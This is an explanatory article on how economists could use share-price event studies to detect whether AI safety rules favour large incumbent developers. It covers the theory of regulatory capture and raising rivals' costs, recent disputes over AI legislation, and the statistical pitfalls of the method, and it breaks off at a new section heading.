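# Using stock-market reactions to detect whether AI safety rules advantage incumbents

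## How could a safety rule make a large company richer?

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's value. They compare the return on the company's shares around an announcement with the return they would have expected without it. They have used this method to study regulation for decades. When a government announces a rule, investors revise what they think the affected companies will earn, and share prices move. If a large company's shares rise on news of a rule meant to restrain it, one explanation is that investors expect the rule to hurt its competitors more.

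The same question now arises with artificial intelligence. Governments have begun to write safety rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these companies ask for such rules, and their critics accuse them of wanting protection from competition. Economists worked out most of the relevant reasoning between 1971 and 1983, mainly by thinking about oil, airlines and trucking. They call a large, established firm that is already in the market when a rule is introduced an *incumbent*.

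### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit rather than to protect the public. He reasoned that an industry can profit from the government's power to coerce, which no company has, by obtaining subsidies, keeping out new firms, holding back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or having officials fix its prices.

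Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry, and his oil example shows why an industry might prefer that control even to a cash subsidy. Import quotas on petroleum cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have pleased the industry as much, but refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer that opened a refinery. Airlines were similarly protected from new competitors, because the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed them, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

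Stigler's statistical test used the limits that every American state set on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when the railways were losing short-haul freight to them. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where rail hauls were longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where a larger share of the roads had a good surface. For four-wheel trucks, these variables accounted for about half of the variation between states. A wish to protect the highways would also explain the result on road surfaces, so the test is better evidence that interests shape rules than that interests alone shape them.

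Two of Stigler's qualifications are often left out when people summarize his theory. He accepted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurt the industry they cover, though he thought these were exceptional. He also thought that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. A rule can therefore benefit an industry while giving its largest firms the least relative to their size.

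Other regulation fitted his account badly. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, a history of these ideas, gives the case of electric utilities that had to charge every customer the same rate, whether the customer lived beside the grid or 500 miles away. It is hard to see what the utilities gained. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, answered in 1976 with a model of the regulator as a politician. The regulator sets a price *p* to win as much political support, *M*, as possible. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and it grows with the industry's profit, π, because producers are grateful. The regulator does best where

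*M*π × (dπ/d*p*) = −*M*p

The left side is the support that producers add when the price rises slightly, and the right side is the support that consumers withdraw. *M*π and *M*p are the changes in support per unit of profit and of price. At the price a monopolist would choose, a further small rise adds no profit, so the left side is zero, but consumers still withdraw support. The regulator therefore sets a lower price. Producers gain some profit but seldom the full monopoly profit, and some groups of customers, like the remote households with cheap electricity, also benefit.

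*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises Peltzman's argument that a rule can address a real danger, improve health or safety on balance, and still weaken competition. His examples are American drug approval and the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform of 2010. Both impose costs that a large firm can bear more easily than a small one.

### When a cost is worth paying

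Stigler's examples are mostly rules that give an industry some benefit, whereas a safety rule usually costs every firm money. Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can profit from an expense that hurts its competitors more. They compared this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss in the hope of driving rivals out and recovering the money later. Raising rivals' costs is profitable immediately, even if the rivals survive, because a firm with higher costs sells less. They listed government regulation among the ways to do this, and noted that a compulsory product standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

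Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small ones, each of which keeps selling until the cost of one more unit (its marginal cost) reaches that price. Suppose a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost by ΔMC and the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC. The fringe cuts its output and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε<sub>s</sub>)]

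where σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, and ε<sub>s</sub> measures how readily the fringe expands when it does. Take a market share of 60%, with ε at 1 and ε<sub>s</sub> at 2. Each extra dollar of cost for the rivals then lifts the price by about 44 cents, and the dominant firm gains as long as the rule adds less than 44 cents to its own average cost. At a market share of 90% the figure drops to 17 cents, because so few rivals remain to handicap. If buyers can leave freely for something else, it drops to nothing.

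Much of the cost of complying with a safety law does not fit this model, however, because it is fixed. Writing a safety policy or hiring an auditor costs roughly the same however much the company sells. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, points out that earlier work on raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost does not change what it costs to serve one more customer, so it gives the firms that stay in the market no immediate reason to charge more. It can help a large company by driving rivals out or discouraging new ones from starting.

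Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of sales for a firm with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for a firm with $50 million. Most complaints about regulation and small business are about this difference, but it doesn't by itself make the large firm richer. Whether the large firm gains depends on how much profit the small firm had to spare.

Suppose the small firm earns 15% on its sales, or $7.5 million. The rule cuts that to $2.5 million, but the firm stays open because it still makes a profit, so prices do not change. The large firm is $5 million poorer, even though it has lost proportionally less than its rival.

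Now say the small firm earns 8%, or $4 million. The rule turns that into a loss of $1 million, and the firm closes. If twenty such firms close, customers who spent $1 billion a year with them need new suppliers. Suppose the large firm picks up half of those sales and earns 20% on them. It gains $100 million a year, pays $5 million for compliance and ends up $95 million ahead. It would break even with just $25 million of extra sales, half of what one small rival used to sell, or with a price rise of 0.05% on its existing business.

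The second explanation can fail in several ways. If small firms close, their customers may go to another large firm or do without. Young technology companies often run at a loss, so they close when their investors stop funding them, which a $5 million compliance cost may or may not cause. And if the law exempts small firms, only the large company pays.

### An outcome and a process

People who argue about AI rules often confuse incumbent advantage with regulatory capture. *Incumbent advantage* is an outcome in which a rule raises an incumbent's value, whether or not the firm sought the rule. *Regulatory capture* is a process in which an industry shapes a rule or a regulator to serve its own interest instead of the public's. Capture is associated with Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on him that he never used the phrase in his 1971 article. Wei, Ezell and colleagues,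 in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), call a case capture only if a policy goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Under this definition, successful lobbying for a good policy is not capture.

Regulatory capture and an advantage for large firms can occur separately. Drug approval may favour big manufacturers even if none of them asked for it. An industry may also capture a regulator but share the gains so widely that its largest firms benefit little, which is roughly what happened with the refinery quotas. Share prices are evidence only of who benefits. If a developer's shares jumped on the day a safety law passed, the jump would look the same whether the company had drafted the bill or fought it.

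### The argument over AI rules

The best-known accusation of capture comes from David Sacks, an adviser on AI to the Trump administration. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. By August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he was in effect accusing Anthropic of raising rivals' costs. He said it was using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it could easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models.

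Start-up groups make a more mundane argument, that a company must pay the fixed cost of compliance again in each state. S&P Global's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025) counted roughly 1,370 bills in state legislatures by July 2025, and about 100 measures that 38 states had adopted or enacted. The start-up advocacy group Engine objected to the audit and transparency duties in New York's RAISE Act, and a trade association for small technology firms warned that fifty different frameworks would require extensive compliance work even if each one was mild. Many of these bills deal with fake intimate images or discrimination, so the count overstates the case against safety rules in particular. But costs still multiply for any duty that a company must meet separately in every state.

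The strongest case involves open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that these models are harder to keep safe because the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse after release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports this argument and also notes that developers of closed models stand to benefit from closer regulatory scrutiny of open ones. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would cost a closed developer almost nothing, while an open-weight developer could not comply at all. Such a rule is very close to the product standard that Salop and Scheffman described. If Amodei is right about the danger, open-weight developers' inability to withdraw their models makes the rule sensible as well as profitable for their closed competitors. The timing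 also adds to suspicion. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American laboratories are sounding the alarm just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their lead.

Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, also warned in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He would presumably profit from such an oligopoly, so his warning is harder to dismiss than the same warning from a competitor.

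Defenders of the rules reply that the recent laws target the leading companies. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, it stressed that the bill covered large companies and exempted start-ups and smaller firms. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered Sacks by arguing that simple national standards could protect smaller firms. With such a size threshold, only the large firm in the example above would pay to comply.

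SB 53 could still favour some large developers even though it exempts start-ups. Anthropic also said that the law would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. A congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that large companies may want a law like this because it costs them little and forces competitors to meet the same standard. With start-ups exempt, those competitors would be other large developers that had spent less on safety. Some incumbents could then gain at the expense of others, and a test that only compared large firms with small ones would miss it.

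The high cost of training also supports the defenders' case. Wei and colleagues interviewed an economist who said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Spending $5 million on compliance would add half a per cent to that cost. The economist's argument seems right for anyone trying to build a frontier model from scratch, but much less so for a small company that adapts someone else's model.

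A company may also support a rule because it thinks the risk is real. The Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for more government oversight in September 2026. They may share a fear or an interest, and an outsider can't tell which from the request alone. Companies' positions on particular bills are more informative because they often differ. Anthropic supported the AI safety language in a Massachusetts bill while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Miller's *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than twenty other technology companies in urging Washington to avoid broad restrictions on open-weight models.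 Since some of the world's richest companies are on the side that claims to speak for small ones, any theory that "the incumbents" want regulation has to specify which incumbents.

Within a few months, critics accused Anthropic of seeking rules that were too strict and rules that were too weak, and both groups said it was doing so for money. The accusation of weakness concerned a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress, and read it as a victory of the company's business interests over its safety concerns. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

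Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and think tanks, none of them then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and most interviewees did not think that American policy was captured at that point. One of the three doubted that companies were seeking regulatory barriers yet, because AI developers had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer holds, since by June 2026 Anthropic had a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to go public, as Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported. The interviews show what informed people thought in early 2024 but are poor evidence of what companies want now.

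### Why look at share prices

Statements from the participants cannot settle whether a safety rule favors large companies, because their motives are private and the accusers have interests too. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies' complaints about regulatory capture, which seem to serve the companies that make them. Financial accounts do not help much either, because profits arrive years after a rule, when many other things have also changed.

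Share prices avoid some of these problems. Investors pay today for a company's expected future profits, so a share price can reflect an effect that will take ten years to appear in the accounts. News of a rule comes out on a known date, and often at a known time, so a researcher knows when to look for the effect. Traders also risk their own or their clients' money when they judge who will gain from a law, unlike people who only give speeches about it.

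Suppose the large firm in the worked example earns $2 billion a year and the market values it at $40 billion. If investors expect the extra $95 million every year and discount future income at 10%, the rule is worth $950 million to them now, and the shares should rise by about 2.4%. If the rivals survive and the firm only pays its $5 million a year, the shares should fall by about 0.13%. Large technology shares commonly move by 1% or more on days with little news.

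## How does an event study measure the effect of a rule?

An event study has to separate a rule's effect on a share price from the movement that would have happened anyway. Eugene Fama and three colleagues developed the modern procedure in a 1969 study of stock splits, and it has changed little since. In a 1981 article, G. William Schwert of the University of Rochester made the first systematic case for applying it to regulation. A large number of studies have since done so, according to Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization*.

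### The calculation

The researcher first picks the event and the *event window*, the days or minutes over which to measure the reaction. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997), a widely used guide to the method, notes that researchers usually include at least the day of the announcement and the day after, because some news comes out after the market closes. Newspaper dates cause a similar problem, since a story in Tuesday's paper may report something traders heard on Monday afternoon.

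The next step is to estimate how the share normally behaves. Most studies use the market model:

R<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>i</sub>R<sub>mt</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

Here R<sub>it</sub> is the return on share *i* on day *t*, and R<sub>mt</sub> is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share moves with the market, so a share with a beta of 1.2 typically rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on days when the market is flat, usually close to zero, and ε is the rest of the share's return that day. The researcher estimates α and β from earlier returns, often over 120 or 250 trading days, ending before the event window begins so that the reaction to the rule cannot distort the estimate of normal behaviour.

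The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the return that the model predicts from the market's movement. Adding up the abnormal returns over the event window gives the *cumulative abnormal return*, or CAR:

AR<sub>it</sub> = R<sub>it</sub> − (α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>i</sub>R<sub>mt</sub>)

CAR<sub>i</sub> = sum of AR<sub>it</sub> over the event window

Suppose a government announces a rule on a day when the market falls 1.0%, and the shares of a company with a beta of 1.2 rise 0.8%. With an alpha of zero, the model predicts a fall of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is 0.8% − (−1.2%) = 2.0%. The researcher multiplies this by the company's market value just before the event to get a dollar amount. If the company was worth $500 billion, the abnormal gain to shareholders is $10 billion, compared with a raw gain of $4 billion.

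The last step is to ask whether an ordinary day could have produced the same number. Suppose the company's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 1.5% over the earlier period. The test statistic is the abnormal return divided by that standard deviation:

t = 2.0% ÷ 1.5% ≈ 1.3

Researchers usually want a *t* of at least 1.96 in either direction, which occurs by chance about 5% of the time. A *t* of 1.3 or more in either direction occurs by chance on about 18% of ordinary days, so the $10 billion may have nothing to do with the rule. To pass the usual test, the abnormal return would have had to reach 2.9%, or almost $15 billion.

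A longer window makes the test harder to pass. Over *L* days, the standard deviation of the CAR is the daily standard deviation multiplied by √*L*. If the company's abnormal return on the second day is −0.3%, the two-day CAR is 1.7%, its standard deviation is 2.1% and *t* drops to 0.8.

Researchers normally deal with this noise by averaging over many events. MacKinlay's example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993. When earnings beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, the average abnormal return on the day was just under 1%. That is about half the 2.0% in the example above, yet its *t* was 9.3, because the average covered 189 announcements. MacKinlay also calculated the method's *statistical power*, the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if it exists. If the rule is worth 2% to a company and the daily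 standard deviation is also 2%, a test on one company detects the effect 17% of the time. A test on 20 companies detects it 99% of the time, as long as their abnormal returns are independent.

### What investors already expected

Investors rarely first learn of a rule on the day a government announces it. If they already thought the rule was possible, the stock price before the announcement included part of the rule's effect, and the announcement moved the price by only the remainder. Economists call this *partial anticipation*.

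Let V be the company's value if the rule never takes effect, G the change in that value if it does, and *p* the probability that investors give the rule. Setting aside any extra return investors demand for the risk, the market value of the company is

P = V + *p*G

An announcement that raises the probability from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub> changes the market value by (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)G. Dividing by P, the value before the announcement, gives the abnormal return, and rearranging gives the full effect of the rule:

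G ÷ P = AR ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)

If the announcement in the example raised the chance of the rule from 30% to 50%, the full effect is 2.0% ÷ 0.2 = 10% of the company's value, or $50 billion.

The correction depends heavily on probabilities that nobody observes directly. The same price change would imply an effect of 40% if the chance had risen from 30% to 35%, but only 4% if it had risen from 30% to 80%. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies both the estimate and its standard error by five, so *t* stays at 1.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9% to 4.9% for the abnormal return and from about −5% to 25% for the full effect.

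The formula also assumes that the announcement changes only the chance that the rule will pass, but legislators often change its content at the same time. Suppose a committee raises a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 50% but weakens it, so that its value to the company drops from 10% of the share price to 6%. Before the vote, the bill added 0.3 × 10% = 3% to the share price. Afterwards it adds 0.5 × 6% = 3%. The price does not move, so an event study of the vote would find no effect, even though passing the weakened bill would still be worth 6% to the company.

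### Why regulation is harder to study than earnings or mergers

Earnings announcements have a known date, and analysts' forecasts show how much of the news was a surprise. Mergers are often a surprise, and their effects are large. In a sample of 663 takeovers that MacKinlay cites, the target companies' shareholders gained more than 20% on average. But a rule usually takes shape over years, through proposals, hearings, leaks, drafts and votes, and each of these shifts the odds of its adoption a little.

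Suppose a rule would raise a company's share price by 10%, and its chance of becoming law rises from 5% to 30% when a committee takes it up, then to 50%, then to 90% after the main vote, and to 100% when the president signs it. The signing is the easiest date to find, but it moves the price by only about 1%, less than the standard deviation of an ordinary day's return. A researcher who identified all four dates would find abnormal returns adding up to about 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 3%, giving a *t* of about 3.2. If the same news leaked out gradually over six months, the researcher would have to measure the whole period. The standard deviation would then be about 17%, and *t* would be less than 0.6.

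*Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (Binder, 1985) tested twenty major changes in American regulation since 1887, using announcement dates from standard sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, as most researchers did. The tests had little ability to detect any effect with either monthly or daily data. Binder found that investors had generally anticipated the formal announcements in cases where it was unclear when expectations had changed. An event study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a rule did nothing, particularly if the study used only the official dates.

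Anticipation can also mislead researchers about which companies gained. *Identifying the Heterogeneous Impact of Highly Anticipated Events* (2022) uses simulations to show that ordinary noise in companies' share prices while investors wait for an event is enough to reshuffle the ranking of winners and losers. Some researchers study surprises instead. *Impact of Regulations on Firm Value* (2023) uses the 2016 American presidential election, though an election also changes expectations about taxes and trade.

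Another difficulty is that governments often regulate in response to something that has itself moved share prices. Smith, Bradley and Jarrell (1986), in *Studying Firm-Specific Effects of Regulation with Stock Market Data*, give the example of late 1973, when OPEC quadrupled the world price of oil and American policymakers responded by regulating oil prices. Oil companies' share prices then reflected both events, so the prices alone cannot show how much of the change came from the regulation. An AI safety rule that followed a serious accident would raise the same problem.

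### Many companies, one date

A rule usually affects every company it covers on the same day. Economists call this *event clustering*. It makes a sample look larger than it is, because companies in the same industry tend to move together even after the market model has removed the general movement of the market. If *n* companies each have an abnormal return with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

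(σ² ÷ *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

A test that ignores the correlation uses only σ² ÷ *n*, so even a small correlation can cause many false alarms when *n* is large. Kolari and Pynnönen, in *Event-Study Methodology*, calculated that with 100 companies and an average correlation of 0.05, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one more than 40% of the time. Those 100 companies carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and adding more companies could never raise that above 20. For large technology shares the correlation could easily be higher. At 0.2, ten companies carry less information than four independent ones.

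The simplest remedy is to combine the companies into one portfolio and treat it as a single share:

R<sub>pt</sub> = α + βR<sub>mt</sub> + γD<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>

R<sub>pt</sub> is the portfolio's return, and D<sub>t</sub> is 1 on the event day and 0 on every other day, so γ is the portfolio's abnormal return that day. The portfolio's ordinary daily swings already reflect the tendency of its members to move together, so a standard error based on them accounts for that tendency. But the portfolio's return hides differences between its members. If a rule raises the share prices of half the companies by 3% and lowers those of the other half by 3%, γ is zero. This is a serious drawback when looking for an incumbent advantage.

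A joint regression system avoids that by giving each company its own equation and γ, and estimating the equations together with the correlations between their errors. The researcher can then test whether every γ is zero, or whether the large company's γ is higher than a small one's. MacKinlay warns that such tests are often unreliable in small samples and often have little power against effects of a plausible size. The number of correlations also grows quickly, from 45 for ten companies to 4,950 for 100, which is a lot to estimate from 250 days of returns.

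Kolari and Pynnönen's remedy is to correct the test statistic afterwards. They start from a standard test that scales each company's abnormal return by its usual volatility, so that noisy shares count for less, and then shrink the result:

adjusted *t* = *t* × √[(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)]

where *r* is the average correlation between the companies' abnormal returns in the estimation period. With ten companies and an *r* of 0.2, a *t* of 3.0 shrinks to 1.6 and is no longer significant. They tried the correction on random samples of electronics companies, with randomly chosen dates and no real event. The uncorrected statistics usually varied more than 1.5 times as much as they should have. The corrected ones behaved almost as the theory predicts, except in samples of only ten companies, and a study of AI developers might well be that small. In the published version, *Event Study Testing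 with Cross-sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns* (2010), they also found the portfolio method less powerful than the alternatives.

The correction covers a group's average reaction, but many researchers want to know whether one kind of company reacted more than another, for example large ones more than small ones. In *Past is Prologue*, Cohn, Johnson and colleagues (2024) showed that the usual test of such differences can fail badly. They picked three dates in 2019: a tentative trade deal between the United States and China, a British parliamentary vote against leaving the EU without a deal, and a "Blood Moon" lunar eclipse. The link between a company's investment and its share return was statistically significant on all three dates, and for the eclipse it was negative, as superstition would predict. It was also significant on 49% of all trading days that year.

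They tested eight company characteristics in the same way over 7,811 trading days between 1991 and 2021. On average, a characteristic was significantly linked to returns at the 5% level on 42% of days. Adjusting for correlation within industries lowered this to 29%, still almost six times the 5% expected by chance. Company size was among the worst, significant on close to half of all days even at the stricter 1% level. Routine news nearly always favours either large companies or small ones. A researcher who found that large companies beat small ones on the day of a new safety law might have found the same thing the day before.

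Their remedy is to use placebo dates. The researcher runs the same comparison on each of the 199 trading days before the event and ranks the event day among all 200. If the gap between large and small companies is among the ten most extreme, it is significant at the 5% level. None of the three results for 2019 remains significant under this test. Cohn and colleagues also developed a more sensitive version that gives less weight to companies whose shares move together, and it detected artificial effects nearly twice as often. Only 13% of the comparable papers they found in the three leading finance journals over ten years had used placebo dates. Cohn's replication files for *Past is Prologue* (2026) now include the data and code.

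Placebo dates also help when there is only one company to study. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* tested the standard approach on American share prices from 2000 to 2007 and found that it performs poorly for a single company, with too many false alarms or missed effects. The paper proposes comparing the company's abnormal return on the event day with its own earlier abnormal returns. If 20 of the previous 250 days had abnormal returns of at least 2.0% in either direction, the chance of seeing such a move without any event is about 8%, whatever the distribution of returns.

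A study that covers several rules can instead count each rule as one observation. *Do Cryptocurrency Markets Differentiate Infrastructure from Regulatory Shocks* (2026) averages the reaction across cryptocurrencies for each event and then resamples those averages. This accounts for the correlation between assets on the same day but leaves only as many observations as there are events.

### Whether the rule caused the price change

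Even a significant abnormal return is only a gap between the actual return and a model's prediction, and the model may be wrong. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, worked out when the gap measures the effect of the event. With one event date, the error in the abnormal return includes

(β − estimated β) × R<sub>m</sub>

so a mistake in beta does more harm when the market moves a lot. If the true beta in the worked example is 1.4 instead of 1.2, the error on a day when the market falls 1% is 0.2 percentage points. On a day when it falls 6%, the error is 1.2 points, more than half of the supposed effect. Other influences that the market model leaves out, such as a shift in demand for technology shares, add errors of the same kind.

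Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a study of Timothy Geithner's selection as American Treasury Secretary in November 2008. The study had found that financial companies connected to him gained substantially, but the market moved by more than 6% on several of the relevant days. The effect disappeared when Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of unaffected shares chosen because it closely tracked the connected companies beforehand. For companies joining the S&P 500 index, however, the estimated announcement effect barely depends on the model, because those events are spread over many dates and the errors largely cancel out.

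News of a rule looks more like the Geithner case, because it usually comes on one or a few dates that the government chose in response to events. A synthetic control could help, but only if the rule does not affect the shares in it. The shares that best track a large AI company are probably those of its suppliers, customers and rivals, and a rule on AI would affect them too.

Many researchers try to avoid these problems by measuring prices over a few minutes, which keeps out most unrelated news. But Casini and McCloskey (2024) show in *Identification, Estimation and Inference in High-Frequency Event Study Regressions* that a narrow window is not enough to identify a causal effect. For instance, it can't correct for what investors already expected, or separate the effect of a new safety rule from that of a subsidy announced in the same speech.

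The researcher's own choices can also produce a result. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had AI agents rebuild 324 finance papers that study the effects of events such as the Dodd-Frank Act and then redo each analysis in every defensible way. The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates. On average, only 25% of the defensible versions gave a result in the published direction that was significant at the 10% level. Some of the failures may be due to differences in data, and most of these papers examine outcomes other than announcement returns. Claims about an event's immediate effects held up in 35 percentage points more of the versions, although that comparison rests on only eight papers. Share prices on the day of an announcement are a very immediate outcome, but a researcher studying a rule still has to choose the date, the length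 of the window, the market index and the list of affected companies.

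## Which pattern of price moves would show an advantage for incumbents?

Suppose the passage of a safety law causes a large AI developer's shares to rise 2% more than the market that day. Investors may expect the law to burden smaller competitors or reassure customers, or they may be relieved that a stricter bill won't pass. Any of these would raise the developer's share price, so the rise alone can't show which explanation is right. But the explanations have different implications for small rivals, for suppliers such as chip makers and cloud providers, and for businesses that buy AI services.

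### Four explanations and the prices they predict

The table shows which way each group's shares should move, relative to the market, if only one explanation applies. A zero means little or no change. Shelter has two rows because protection from lawsuits and protection from a harsher rule affect customers differently.

| Explanation | Incumbents | Small rivals | Suppliers | Business customers | Hard to tell apart from |
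|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cost | − | − | 0 or − | 0 or − | No effect, if the cost is small |
| Raising rivals' costs | + | − | 0 or − | − | Shelter from liability that only incumbents get |
| Customer trust | + | + | + | + | Shelter from a harsher rule |
| Shelter from liability | + | + or − | 0 or + | − | Raising rivals' costs, if only incumbents qualify |
| Shelter from a harsher rule | + | + | + | + | Customer trust |

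If a rule only adds costs, every company it covers pays for compliance and none wins enough business from the others to make up for it. Incumbents and small rivals both lose value, and small rivals lose a larger percentage if the cost is fixed. If the law exempts small rivals, their share prices should stay the same or rise slightly. A fixed cost hardly affects suppliers or business customers, because a developer that hires an auditor still buys as many chips and has no new reason to raise its prices. A cost that grows with use, such as a safety check on every request, makes developers charge more and sell less, so suppliers and business customers lose value too.

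When a rule raises rivals' costs, the price of AI services goes up by more than incumbents' own costs do, so incumbents gain and small rivals lose. Business customers also lose, because they pay more and have fewer developers to choose from. They buy less, so suppliers sell slightly less, unless the rule creates work for suppliers, for example by requiring tests that use a lot of computing power.

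A rule can also make people more willing to buy. A hospital that won't give an AI model access to patient records might change its mind if the law required independent testing. If hospitals then trust developers of every size, those developers all win customers, their suppliers sell more, and the customers get a service worth more to them than its price. But if hospitals trust only the developers that can afford the tests, small rivals lose business to incumbents.

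Shelter from liability reduces the lawsuit risk a developer faces when its model causes harm, provided it follows the rule. Incumbents gain the most in dollars because they have the most money to lose in court. Small rivals also gain if they qualify, but they lose if only incumbents can, because they still bear a risk that incumbents no longer face. Suppliers may gain a little if developers expand. Business customers lose because they can no longer recover their losses from the developer, though a lower price may offset part of this.

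Shelter from a harsher rule is harder to detect, because the company's shares rise even though the rule costs it money. Suppose investors think there is a 50% chance of a harsh rule that would cut an incumbent's value by 10%, and otherwise expect no rule. The shares then trade at 95% of what they would be worth if nobody were considering a rule. If the government abandons the harsh rule and adopts a mild one that cuts the company's value by 2%, the shares go to 98%, a rise of about 3.2%, although the company would have preferred no rule. Small rivals, suppliers and customers also gain if the harsh rule would have hurt them.

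Share prices cannot distinguish this kind of relief from customer trust, because every group's shares rise in both cases. A researcher would need later evidence, such as whether sales grew faster than analysts had forecast before the rule. An announcement that reveals news about the technology can also lift all four groups. It is similarly hard to tell whether a rule raises rivals' costs or shields only incumbents from liability, but this matters less because both give incumbents an advantage.

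If incumbents' shares rise and small rivals' shares fall, the rule may have raised rivals' costs, or it may have moved customers towards developers they now have good reason to trust. The share prices of business customers are often the most useful evidence for distinguishing these explanations, because customers lose if the rule raised rivals' costs and gain if it gave them a better service.

### What merger researchers learned

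Economists had the same problem with mergers. When two competitors announce a merger and their shares rise, investors may expect lower costs or higher prices, and antitrust authorities want to know which. In 1983 Espen Eckbo and Robert Stillman separately published papers that looked at the share prices of rivals outside the deal. If a merger lets the industry charge more, rivals' shares should rise too, because they can also sell at the higher price. If it makes the merged company more efficient, that company can undercut its rivals, and their shares should fall.

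Eckbo saw that rivals' shares might rise for a harmless reason, because a merger can alert investors to savings that other companies in the industry could make by combining too. Eckbo therefore also looked at the day the government challenged the merger. If investors had expected the merger to raise product prices, the challenge should have made rivals' shares fall.

Stillman examined 11 mergers that the government had challenged and found no abnormal returns among rivals in nine of them. Eckbo studied 65 challenged mergers and found that rivals' shares rose on average when companies announced the mergers but did not fall when the government challenged them. The target companies' shares did drop sharply at that point, so the challenge was news to investors. Eckbo concluded that the government had been challenging mergers that did not reduce competition.

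Later researchers added the companies that buy from the merging firms. *Beyond the shareholders* (Golubov, 2025) surveys this work, including a study by Fee and Thomas of 554 mergers between competitors. Fee and Thomas identified business customers through a rule that makes companies disclose any customer responsible for at least 10% of sales. These customers' abnormal returns were indistinguishable from zero, which is evidence against higher prices. More recent studies found harm under particular conditions. Fathollahi, Harford and Klasa found that, in concentrated industries, producer prices rose more after mergers and the shares of customer companies did worse when the products had few close substitutes.

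Their results suggest checking whether price moves differ across firms as the explanation predicts, as well as measuring the average move. If an AI rule works by raising rivals' costs, the incumbents that compete most closely with small developers should gain most, and the customers with the fewest alternatives should lose most. A reversal like Eckbo's would also help. If a law's passage raised incumbents' share prices because it burdened their rivals, a veto or a court ruling against the law should lower those prices.

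### Objections to the merger test

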